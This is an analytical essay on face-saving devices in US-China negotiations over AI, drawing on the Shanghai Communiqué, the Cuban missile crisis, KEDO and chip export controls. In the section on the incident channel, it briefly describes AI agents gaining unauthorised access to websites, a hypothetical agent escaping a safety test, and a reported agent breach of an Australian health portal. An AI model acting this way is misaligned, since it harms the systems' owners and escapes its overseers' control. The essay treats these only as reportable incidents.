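The same summit produced a good example of constructive ambiguity. Both governments promised a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained what Beijing means by these terms in the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, part of a supplement giving the Chinese view. He said respect covers territorial integrity and "core interests", fairness means not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", and reciprocity means that neither country stands above the other. Trump's administration has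 used "reciprocal" since 2025 mainly for tariffs imposed in response to other countries' trade barriers, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses the word in its headline. Beijing could quote its definition of fairness against Trump's promise to keep a large lead in AI, and Trump could reply that he never agreed to that definition.

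### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The meeting on 19 November is a harder case, because accounts differ about what the presidents agreed to do. In the Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Xinhua reporters 杨 and 王 (2026) write that Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep "artificial intelligence" under human control, and that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". So Beijing let each president keep his own word for the technology even in its own account. The reporters don't mention military decisions.

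Bessent described the understanding in several ways in his television interview the next day. In the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human involved.

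Suppose an American commander approves an attack, and AI-controlled drones then choose their own targets for six hours. The operation complies with the last of Bessent's versions because a human was involved in launching it, but it breaks the first unless a human also takes part in choosing each target. Whether the drones are "under human control", as Xi put it, depends on what he meant.

The existing policies of the United States and China don't settle what human control requires. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a person to approve every shot. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable only if they met several conditions, including operating without any human intervention and being impossible to switch off. Both governments could therefore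 endorse human control without giving up any weapons.

Xi may have accepted the military point privately and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have interpreted Xi's general statement as a military promise. Beijing's silence is still informative, because both governments published the sentence about human control over the use of nuclear weapons in November 2024, and Chinese officials could have followed that example if they wanted to publicize a broader promise.

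### When everyone has to sign the same text

The host of a large summit usually wants signatures on one document, so separate accounts don't help. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Both adjectives were awkward for the Trump administration, which was dismantling diversity programmes and had just announced that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. But Vice President JD Vance also attacked excessive regulation in his speech at the summit, so different adjectives might not have persuaded him.

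The British government, by contrast, said the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security. A vague text is easier for some governments to sign, but others may see no point in signing it.

At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the Indian hosts did get the United States, Britain, China and dozens of other countries to endorse the same declaration. It concentrated on economic growth and wider access to AI, and its main initiatives were voluntary. During the summit, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government could still endorse the declaration because it didn't create any global governance. The comparison suggests that wording can win signatures, but the hosts also asked for very little, so the wording doesn't fully explain the endorsements.

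In Shenzhen, officials from the 21 members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) argued over vocabulary until the last days. According to UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026), Taiwan's delegation said the main disputes were over concepts, names and terms, including "AI" and "SI", but warned against seeing them simply as a fight between the United States and China. The final document is officially called the "Shenzhen Outlook", although leaders at earlier meetings had usually issued a "Declaration". Xinhua nonetheless reported that the leaders had unanimously adopted a declaration.

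APEC's leaders did little more on AI than praise the forum's efforts to advance discussions, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). In *Shenzhen APEC*, Singh (2026) argues that the consensus wording concealed the differences over AI instead of resolving them. APEC itself depends on a neutral term, calling its members "economies" rather than countries, which allows Taiwan to take part alongside China.

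### The Shanghai Communiqué

The United States and China have used parallel statements for much more serious disagreements. When President Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972, the two countries had no diplomatic relations. They had fought each other in Korea, and the United States still recognised the government in Taiwan as the government of all China.

Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger had brought a draft communiqué to Beijing the previous October. Like most communiqués, it stressed common ground and covered the disagreements with vague language. Premier Zhou Enlai rejected it on Mao Zedong's instructions and proposed that each side state its own position openly. Kissinger was taken aback but came to see the advantages. Listing the disputes frankly would reassure each government's allies that it had not abandoned its principles, and would make the few points of agreement more believable.

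The communiqué therefore contains long passages that begin "The U.S. side stated" or "The Chinese side stated". In its section on Taiwan, China declared that the island was a province of China and that American forces must leave. The United States wrote that it "acknowledges" that all Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain there is one China, of which Taiwan is a part, and that it "does not challenge that position", without saying that the position was correct. State Department officials, who saw the text very late, wanted to remove the word "all" because some people in Taiwan did not hold this view, but the Chinese wouldn't reopen the text.

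Washington also affirmed an "ultimate objective" of withdrawing its forces from Taiwan and promised to reduce them as tension in the area diminished. This wording left unclear what Washington had to do, and it could easily have led to a quarrel. It didn't, partly because many of those forces were there to support the war in Vietnam, which was ending. The last American troops left in 1979, when Washington switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing.

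The United States and China never settled their argument over Taiwan's status. The Chinese text of the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations used *chengren* for "acknowledges", a stronger word that can mean "recognises". Washington replied that it was bound by the English text, and both governments have tolerated the discrepancy since.

An AI agreement could use this format. The United States could state that it intends to remain the world leader in AI, China could state that it opposes attempts to contain its technology, and a joint section could then set out the agreed limit. Each leader could point to a paragraph in which his government conceded nothing.

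### The letter after the Hainan collision

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan without permission, and China detained its crew of 24.

Beijing demanded an apology. Washington refused because it believed that its plane had been flying legally in international airspace and that the fighter pilot had caused the crash. American officials first offered "regret", then "sorry", and the two sides spent days negotiating a letter, which Ambassador Joseph Prueher signed on 11 April. He wrote that the Americans were "very sorry" for the loss suffered by the Chinese people and Wang's family, and "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance, but he did not accept blame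 for the collision.

The Chinese government translated the phrase as *shenbiao qianyi*, a formal expression of deep regret or apology, and its media reported that the United States had apologised. Secretary of State Colin Powell said there was nothing to apologise for. China released the crew after 11 days in detention.

The letter worked because Beijing's part of the bargain was to release the crew, and whether it had done so didn't depend on how anyone translated the letter. The negotiators had put off the harder questions, including the return of the plane, compensation and whether American surveillance flights so close to China should continue. China refused to let the plane fly home, so a Russian cargo aircraft took it away in pieces that summer. Beijing asked for about $1 million in costs and rejected Washington's offer of $34,567. The surveillance flights resumed within weeks, and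 in 2014 the Pentagon accused a Chinese fighter of flying dangerously close to another American plane near Hainan.

### South Korean reactors for North Korea

A neutral name helped North Korea accept nuclear reactors from South Korea, with which it was still technically at war. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze the reactors and reprocessing plant that could produce plutonium for bombs. The United States promised to arrange for two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for that purpose, by a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first one was ready.

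South Korea was going to pay most of the cost and insisted on supplying its own reactor model. North Korea's leaders had long told their people that the South was a backward American puppet, so they refused to accept anything labelled South Korean.

The solution combined a new organisation with a choice of wording. In March 1995 the United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to sign the reactor contracts, so that Pyongyang didn't have to deal directly with Seoul. After talks in Kuala Lumpur, the American and North Korean negotiators announced in June that KEDO would select the reactor model, which they described as the advanced version of "U.S.-origin design and technology currently under production". South Korea was building reactors that fitted this description at Ulchin, to a design its engineers had adapted from an American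 one. On the same day as the negotiators' announcement, KEDO's board announced that it had chosen the South Korean model and a South Korean company as the main contractor.

That compromise lasted as long as the agreement did. South Korean engineers started preparing the site in 1997, and North Korea kept its plutonium plants frozen for eight years.

The agreement failed for other reasons. Construction fell years behind, and workers didn't pour the concrete for the first reactor's foundations until August 2002. The oil often came late because Congress was reluctant to pay for it. North Korea had to let inspectors examine its past plutonium production after a "significant portion" of the project was complete but before the key nuclear components arrived. American officials wanted the inspections to start early because they would take several years, but the North Koreans said they weren't due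 yet.

In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea over a secret programme to enrich uranium, another way to make material for a bomb. The freeze covered the plutonium plants by name but dealt with enrichment only indirectly, through a promise to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas had renounced it. KEDO suspended oil deliveries in November, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003, North Korea announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. KEDO abandoned the half-built reactors in 2006.

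An explicit ban on enrichment would have removed one of North Korea's excuses. It might not have stopped a government that was already hiding its enrichment programme, so bad drafting explains only part of the deal's collapse.

### When the obligation is the vague part

North Korea could call the reactors American without changing what anyone had to build or freeze. Vagueness of that kind does little harm. But when negotiators are vague about what a party must do, they only postpone the dispute until someone has to do it.

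In a communiqué with China in August 1982, the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually, but it gave no rate or end date. China took this as a promise to phase out the sales. President Ronald Reagan wrote in a private memorandum that any reduction depended on China's commitment to settling its dispute with Taiwan peacefully. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. China accused him of breaking the communiqué, which his administration denied.

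The new communication channel for AI incidents has the same weakness, because neither government has publicly defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report. Specialists interviewed by VOA gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson also included accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research.

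If an American company's agent escaped from a safety test and broke into a Chinese shipping firm's website without doing damage, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's definition but probably not under Chan's. If Washington kept quiet and Beijing discovered the intrusion, Chinese officials could accuse it of a cover-up, while American officials could honestly reply that nothing reportable had happened. A channel meant to prevent suspicion would then have given Beijing a new reason for it. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal, so such a case is plausible.

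Even the harmless difference between "SI" and "AI" could cause a dispute of this kind. Trump's executive order gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition of super intelligence that reflects what the most advanced systems can do. If the United States adopted a definition that covered only those systems, China might count an accident with an older model as an AI incident when the United States did not.

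The governments can use different names for the channel as long as they agree on what to report through it. They would find it much easier to agree on a threshold for reporting before a serious incident than during one, when each proposed definition would imply that one of them had broken its word. There is still a reasonable case for opening the channel first and defining its use later, since the presidents could announce it in September without waiting for their experts, and Triolo notes that each country first needs rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents to the government.

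## Compensation and private concessions

When no wording makes a concession look acceptable, a government may still make it in return for something else. The other side can provide this compensation openly, which protects the leader who receives it by giving them a gain to show at home, or secretly, which protects the leader who provides it because their own public never learns what they gave up.

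An open payment helps the receiver save face only if the receiver's audience hears about it. The giver's public will hear about it too, and may ask why their government is paying a rival. An open payment can't be leaked, but the giver can still undermine its effect by telling critics at home how little it is worth.

A secret concession should be known only to the two leaders, their go-betweens and a few officials. If the conceding government's voters, legislators or allies find out, its leader looks dishonest as well as weak. Suppose a leader would lose 6 points of face by conceding openly and 10 if a secret concession leaked. If the deal is worth 10 points before any loss of face, and no deal is worth 6, the leader won't concede openly but will concede secretly if the chance of a leak is below 40%.

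A leader who receives a secret concession can't boast about it, so one who needs to show a gain will also want a public concession. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy gave the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev one public concession and one secret one.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The United States had been deploying Jupiter nuclear missiles in Italy and Turkey, within range of Moscow, since 1961. Schwarz (2013) recounts in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* that Kennedy's advisers agreed the Cuban missiles hardly changed the nuclear balance. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara called them "a domestic, political problem".

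Kennedy had warned in September that he would not permit such missiles. On a tape of the first day's meetings, he says he should have said the United States didn't care. But having given the warning, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. In that remark, he seems to have been thinking more about what Moscow might try next than about what voters would do to him.

Kennedy announced a naval blockade on television on 22 October and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. On 26 October, Khrushchev offered in a private letter to withdraw them if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning, Radio Moscow broadcast an additional demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey.

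Many of Kennedy's aides opposed the exchange because it would mean abandoning an ally under pressure. Kennedy told them that any rational person would think it a very fair trade. *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (Kornbluh, 2022) quotes Kennedy's warning that rejecting the offer sounded great that day but wouldn't after 500 air sorties and perhaps an invasion. The same day, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed the pilot.

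That evening, Kennedy replied to Khrushchev in two ways. His public letter, *Message to Chairman Khrushchev Calling for Removal of Soviet Missiles From Cuba* (1962), offered to lift the blockade and give assurances against an invasion once the missiles were leaving under United Nations supervision. He presented these terms as his reading of Khrushchev's proposals, so Khrushchev could accept them without appearing to give in to American demands. The letter didn't mention Turkey by name.

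The president's brother Robert, the attorney general, delivered the rest in person to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The National Security Archive, a Washington organisation that publishes declassified documents, has a translation of Dobrynin's cable about the meeting. According to the cable, Robert Kennedy said that the president could agree to remove the missiles from Turkey but would need four or five months and couldn't say anything about it in public. He said an announcement would tear NATO apart, since the alliance had formally approved the deployment.

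Robert Kennedy also asked for an answer by the next day, but called this a request, not an ultimatum. Dobrynin replied that his government would not accept an ultimatum, and that it was good the Americans realised this. Both men knew that Washington was threatening to bomb the missile sites. Calling the deadline a request allowed Khrushchev to meet it without officially having been given an ultimatum.

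Khrushchev agreed on 28 October. In his reply, which the UMBC Center for History Education reproduces, he said that the missiles had been there to prevent an attack on Cuba and that he trusted Kennedy's promise. He could therefore claim that the missiles had achieved their purpose.

### Two records of one promise

Khrushchev then tried to get the promise about Turkey in writing. Dobrynin delivered a letter on 29 October, and the next day Robert Kennedy asked him to take it back. According to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding and gave his word, but refused to exchange letters because they might surface and do "irreparable harm" to his political career. Dobrynin took the letter back, reasoning that an argument over paperwork would only weaken the promise.

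American records give a different account. Robert Kennedy's *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962) says he told Ambassador Dobrynin that no deal over Turkey was possible. In the typescript, someone crossed out by hand a sentence that mentions "four or five months". His record of the later meeting, the *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), calls Khrushchev's letter misleading and says Dobrynin agreed that there was no arrangement.

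Dobrynin's version is much more likely to be true. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, edited Robert Kennedy's diary for publication as *Thirteen Days*. In 1989 he admitted that the diary had been "very explicit" about Turkey being part of the deal, and that he had removed those passages.

### Keeping the promise without explaining it

Kennedy still had to remove the Jupiters from an ally that wanted to keep them. According to the National Security Archive (2023), officials told Turkey and Italy that they were modernising NATO's forces by replacing the Jupiters with Polaris missiles on submarines, which were much harder to attack. Italy hadn't been part of the deal with Moscow, but removing only the Turkish missiles would have looked suspicious.

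Turkey's generals resisted, so Washington reversed planned cuts in their military aid, sped up deliveries of fighter-bombers and sent a Polaris submarine to visit Izmir. These measures in effect openly compensated Turkey for a concession Washington had secretly made to Moscow.

The US Air Force dismantled the Jupiter missiles without knowing about the deal. McNamara told the official in charge not to ask why he had been given the job. The State Department didn't want anyone to help photographers, but also advised against stopping them from photographing the trucks, because too much mystery would attract attention. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, just under six months after the promise.

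McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later wrote that nine people had been in the room when Kennedy approved the secret message and that, as far as he knew, none of them told anyone. Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not one of the nine. Moscow also had a reason to keep quiet at first, because the Americans had warned that the promise would be void if the Soviets mentioned it. That threat mattered much less once the missiles were gone. But Dobrynin's telegram also recommended continuing the leaders' confidential exchanges, and revealing the promise would have put those at risk.

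The secret came out slowly. *Thirteen Days* disclosed in 1969 that the brothers had discussed the Jupiters with Dobrynin, but it denied any bargain. In 1970 the former Turkish prime minister İsmet İnönü told his parliament that Turkey had learned of a deal in 1963, and Khrushchev's memoirs described the exchange in 1974. In 1982 six former officials, including McNamara and Bundy, acknowledged a secret assurance in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, but still refused to call it a deal. Sorensen's confession followed in 1989.

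Some people had guessed much earlier. Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* cites Henry Kissinger's report that almost everyone in Italy's leadership believed there was an agreement. These suspicions did Kennedy little harm because nobody could prove them.

Khrushchev benefited less from the secrecy because he couldn't publicize his best bargaining result. Fidel Castro felt abandoned, Chinese leaders accused the Soviet Union of capitulating, and when Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, his handling of Cuba was among their complaints. He had been free to tell the Presidium, the small group that ran the Soviet Union, and Sorensen said Kennedy had expected the promise to help Khrushchev there. A secret concession on AI might similarly help Xi Jinping with senior party figures, even if the Chinese public never heard of it.

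### Did secrecy teach a false lesson?

Kennedy's supporters publicly attributed the outcome of the secret bargain to resolve alone. In December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* published an account by two journalists close to the president that accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting "a Munich" because he had favoured trading bases. Kornbluh reports that one journalist had shown Kennedy the passage about Stevenson before publication, and that the other later said Kennedy had edited drafts. Stevenson took the blame for suggesting a trade that Kennedy had secretly made. According to Schwarz, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk also lied to Congress about the exchange.

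Leslie Gelb, a former official who wrote about foreign policy, argued that this story made later presidents more reluctant to compromise. In Gelb and Gwertzman's *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he applies this to negotiations with Iran and the Taliban. Schwarz thinks the same belief in firmness helped lead the United States into Vietnam. Duck of Minerva's *On the Legitimating Effects of Brinksmanship* notes that major academic datasets of international crises also record 1962 as an American victory, which supports theories about the value of having more nuclear weapons.

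Sestanovich (2012) objects in *Of Myths and Missiles* that Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba was a public compromise, and that his admirers praised him for it. More importantly, he argues, Khrushchev told his colleagues he would back down before he heard about the offer to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, because he feared an American attack. If so, the offer made the retreat easier but didn't cause it. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who published Dobrynin's cable in 1994, give the concession more credit and think that threats alone might have failed.

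The claim about Vietnam has another weakness. Johnson may have been misled about the exchange, but his advisers McNamara, Bundy and Rusk all knew about it and later supported escalation in Vietnam, so ignorance can't explain their choices.

A government that hides why a deal succeeded may mislead its successors. Suppose Beijing accepted a limit on AI training partly because an American president had secretly promised it chips. The next president, unaware of the promise, might conclude that chip restrictions had forced Beijing to give in, and might break the agreement by tightening them.

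### When secrecy helps

In Kurizaki's model, a private threat can work where a public one would fail. Suppose government B would lose 4 by doing what government A demands, another 5 if the world saw it yield, and 12 in a war. After a public threat, B thinks there is a 70% chance that A will fight. B would lose 8.4 on average by resisting and 9 by yielding, so it resists. After a private threat, B puts the chance at only 40%. It would then lose 4.8 on average by resisting but only 4 by yielding quietly, so it yields.

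Khrushchev no longer had that choice after 22 October, when Kennedy made his demand on television. Schwarz argues that Kennedy should have used the six days before the speech to propose a private exchange of missiles. That might have avoided the crisis, though Khrushchev could also have stalled until the missiles were ready to fire.

In *Going Private*, Baum examined American behaviour in all international crises from 1946 to 1994 and found that presidents were less likely to speak publicly when American security interests were modest. Baum's explanation is that public scrutiny makes a bad outcome more politically damaging. In *Avoiding Audience Costs*, Jonathan Brown and Anthony Marcum (2011) similarly argue that leaders whose public would punish them for backing down have the most to gain from conceding in private. Democracies may therefore concede more often than their public record suggests.

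Rivals sometimes keep each other's secrets, as Austin Carson (2016) shows in *Facing Off and Saving Face*. From November 1950, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over Korea in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American intelligence heard them speaking Russian on the radio, but the US government kept quiet too. Carson argues that both governments wanted to limit the war, and that publicity would have increased the pressure on them to escalate. He borrows Goffman's idea of a backstage, where people do things that would spoil the public performance.

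The Korean case is about hiding a fight rather than a concession, but it suggests how Washington might respond if it caught a Chinese laboratory slightly exceeding a training limit. A private complaint would let Beijing stop the run without publicly admitting the violation. Relying on private complaints would be a mistake for serious violations, because other governments would need to know that the limit wasn't working.

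Summits are poorly suited to private concessions. Min and Azusa Katagiri warned in 2018 that talks that start with national leaders are less likely to stay private and more likely to become public posturing. The US-China understandings on AI in 2026 came largely from presidential meetings.

### The fourth-best chip

If Washington wanted to compensate Beijing for restraint on AI, the obvious thing to offer would be advanced chips, which China wants and the United States restricts. An episode in 2025 shows how easily the country making such an offer can spoil it.

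In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weakened chip that the company had designed to comply with earlier export limits. It reversed this decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on CNBC that China would not get America's best, second-best or third-best chip. Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* reports that he wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

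Chinese officials found the remarks insulting, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. China's internet regulator told large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20s until it finished a security review. The state planning agency asked technology companies not to buy any Nvidia chips.

Lutnick's remarks make sense as an answer to Americans who objected to selling AI chips to a rival, since the sale was easier to defend if the chip was worth little. But the interview was public, and after it Chinese officials could hardly present the H20 as something they had won.

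Beijing may have wanted Chinese companies to use domestic chips anyway. It had been trying to build its own chip industry for years, and the Financial Times described the regulators as intensifying that effort. Lutnick had also indicated that Washington was selling chips to keep China dependent, which gave Chinese officials good reason to discourage purchases even if they didn't care about the insult. His interview therefore made the deal less valuable to Beijing, as well as harder to accept without losing face.

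Later events support this explanation. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The following month, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told customs officers not to let the H200 in. Nobody had publicly ridiculed that chip in the same way, so the insult over the H20 probably affected the timing and sharpness of Beijing's response more than its aims.

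### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could also get around chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, just as Trump set off for Asia to meet Xi. It took effect on 19 November, the day they met in Shenzhen.

Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides Chinese companies with more than a certain amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because American officials suspect that chips sent there may end up elsewhere.

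China's Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Yet China's published account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Both leaders could then celebrate their friendship without having to respond to each other about chips.

Trump was aware of the problem of face. Asked about disagreements within his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." In a Fox News interview that week, he put Lutnick's offer more politely, suggesting that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

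### Should Washington trade chips for restraint?

Access to chips would give China, as the follower in AI development, a visible gain. Xi could tell his colleagues that he had accepted a limit on training and in return had ended part of an American attempt to hold China back. Washington could also approve more or fewer export licences depending on how much China promised.

Chips would also help China build better AI, which many Americans want to prevent. The same chips that run a hospital's software can train a model. Chips would also be harder to take back than a promise. China could receive 100,000 chips, abandon the training limit a month later and keep the chips.

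Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objects for a different reason. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he argues that making AI safe takes a sustained desire to solve hard technical problems, and that a government doing it as a favour will do it half-heartedly. If Chinese officials only want looser chip controls, he writes, the Americans should walk away.

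This is a strong argument about safety research, where nobody can easily tell whether a laboratory is really trying. It applies less well to a cap on training, because inspectors can count chips and computing time whatever the laboratory's motives. But paying for a cap creates another bad incentive. If Beijing learns that it can be paid for restraint, it may hold back precautions it would have taken without payment, or start risky projects in order to be paid to stop them.

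Renting computing power to China would be safer than selling it chips, because the owner of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer who breaks a promise. The November rule closed much of this route, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will consider licence applications case by case. Washington could therefore approve rentals for companies that accept monitoring. Beijing might well refuse, because it would then depend on computers that Washington can switch off, which is close to what Lutnick said he wanted.

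Chip controls can't replace a training limit. A cluster of 750 H100s running at 40% of its peak speed could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling Scher and colleagues propose, in about 39 days. A Chinese company could therefore reach that ceiling using only computing power that the new rule lets it rent without a licence.

### Could a secret AI concession survive?

Kennedy's former officials stressed in *Time* that he had promised only what a president could deliver without approval or even support from Congress. An American president can also do a lot about chips without Congress, by granting licences or delaying restrictions.

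A US president would find it harder to keep a concession on chip sales secret. The Case Act, which Congress passed in 1972 and later extended to oral agreements, requires the executive branch to report international agreements to Congress, though it can report secret ones in confidence. A president might argue that an informal understanding doesn't count. Senators have also proposed letting Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). A large chip sale also involves manufacturers, shippers, customers and investors, any of whom might disclose it.

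The same news report describes a possible private concession. Megaspeed, a company founded in Singapore, was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to it. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. There is no evidence that Beijing asked for the delay or promised anything in return. If the delay was a favour, it did not stay private. By mid-November the two departments were quarrelling in public, and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

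A limit on training would be even harder to keep secret. Kennedy's promise required one operation that was over in six months, and the crews who carried it out didn't need to know the reason. An AI company would have to keep its engineers from starting larger runs year after year, and they would want to know why. Inspectors would also need to know about the limit to check compliance.

Kennedy removed the missiles openly but hid the connection to the Soviet withdrawal by giving another plausible reason. An American president could do something similar with chips. The November rule is an interim one, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for public comments. The Commerce Department could then relax the rule and cite complaints from industry, while Beijing announced a training limit as a domestic safety measure.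 Reporters would see both changes and might suspect a bargain, but they would have trouble proving it.

Beijing, however, would know about the bargain, and could threaten to reveal it before an American election or let it slip during a later quarrel. Robert Kennedy reduced that danger by refusing to put anything in writing. If Trump did the same, Beijing would be accepting a limit that might have to last for decades in return for only a spoken promise from a president who leaves office in January 2029.

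## Mediators, new findings and shared rules as reasons to give way

Kennedy had a fallback in case Khrushchev rejected the secret promise about Turkey. Dean Rusk, whose account is the only evidence for the plan, said in 1987 that the president had told him to dictate a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official in New York. It proposed that the superpowers withdraw their missiles from both Cuba and Turkey. If Washington gave the signal, Cordier would hand the statement to the UN secretary-general, U Thant, who would present the proposal as his own. Kennedy could then have publicly accepted a UN proposal for a trade he was unwilling to accept publicly from Moscow. Khrushchev gave way before anyone needed the plan.

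The plan relied on political cover, meaning a reason or outside authority that a leader can cite to justify a concession they already think is worth making. A mediator, a court, a scientific finding or a rule that applies to everyone can provide this cover. The leader does what the rival wanted but can tell critics at home that the rival had nothing to do with it.

Suppose a government values a training limit at 10 and racing at 6, but would lose 7 in face by accepting the limit from its rival. The deal is then worth only 3, so the government refuses. If a scientific panel recommends the same limit, about half of the government's critics might accept that it is following the panel. If that halves the loss of face to 3.5, the deal is worth 6.5 and the government signs.

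New evidence can also change what a government wants. A finding that developers were losing control of advanced models might reduce the value of racing from 6 to 3, and the government would then sign even if it lost 6 in face. A mediator who only proposes a midpoint between two positions adds no such information.

### Why waiting for a mediator can make people stubborn

*Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation* (Pruitt and Johnson, 1970) reports the classic experiment on how mediators help negotiators give way. The 96 undergraduates in the study made substantial concessions when a mediator suggested settling halfway between the two negotiators' positions. They also conceded more under high time pressure and when the other negotiator had moved quickly towards agreement. Conceding tended to make people feel weak, and the mediator's intervention relieved that feeling, especially in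 those most torn about whether to concede.

Johnson and Tullar (1972), in *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior*, got a less encouraging result. They gave bargainers either a high or a low need to save face, and varied whether an outsider would suggest a settlement, impose one, choose the best of the bargainers' own proposals, or stay out. Bargainers with a high need to save face were more conciliatory when they expected no outsider to step in. Among those with a low need, bargainers who expected an imposed decision were the most likely to agree.

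The two results are compatible, because receiving a mediator's proposal is different from waiting for one. Suppose one government wants a training ceiling of 10²⁶ operations and the other wants 10²⁴. Both expect a mediator to propose 10²⁵, the midpoint in powers of ten. If the first government comes down to 10²⁵ before the mediator arrives, the midpoint falls to about 3 × 10²⁴, which is further from the ceiling it wants, so it does better to wait.

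A party that expects a mediator also has a face-saving reason to wait. A concession will look less like weakness next month, when it can pass as a response to the mediator. This may explain more of Johnson and Tullar's result than calculations about the settlement do, because some of their bargainers expected the outsider to pick the best proposal on the table, which should have rewarded moderation.

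It is doubtful how far any of this carries over to governments. *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (Druckman, 1993) combined the results of more than 70 bargaining experiments, which usually lasted two hours or less. Time pressure was among the strongest influences on whether people compromised. It made little difference whether onlookers could watch, or whether bargainers represented a group or only themselves.

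That fits poorly with the theory of face, because people who fear looking weak should care about both. But the students in a laboratory can't lose office for looking weak, as a leader can. Druckman also found stronger effects in a simulation that combined several pressures, as a real negotiation does. The experiments are better evidence for the timing problem, which requires only that a bargainer can think one step ahead, than for how much a president would benefit, if at all, from a mediator.

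### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain is offering to bring governments together over AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the Group of 20 in 2027 and wants to use it to reach a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

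A host that writes the first draft can give rivals some of the help a mediator would in saving face. Washington and Beijing still haven't publicly defined the incidents that their new communication channel is for. Each would look for a trap in a definition the other proposed, but both could accept one that Britain proposed for all 20 members, because neither would be adopting the other's text.

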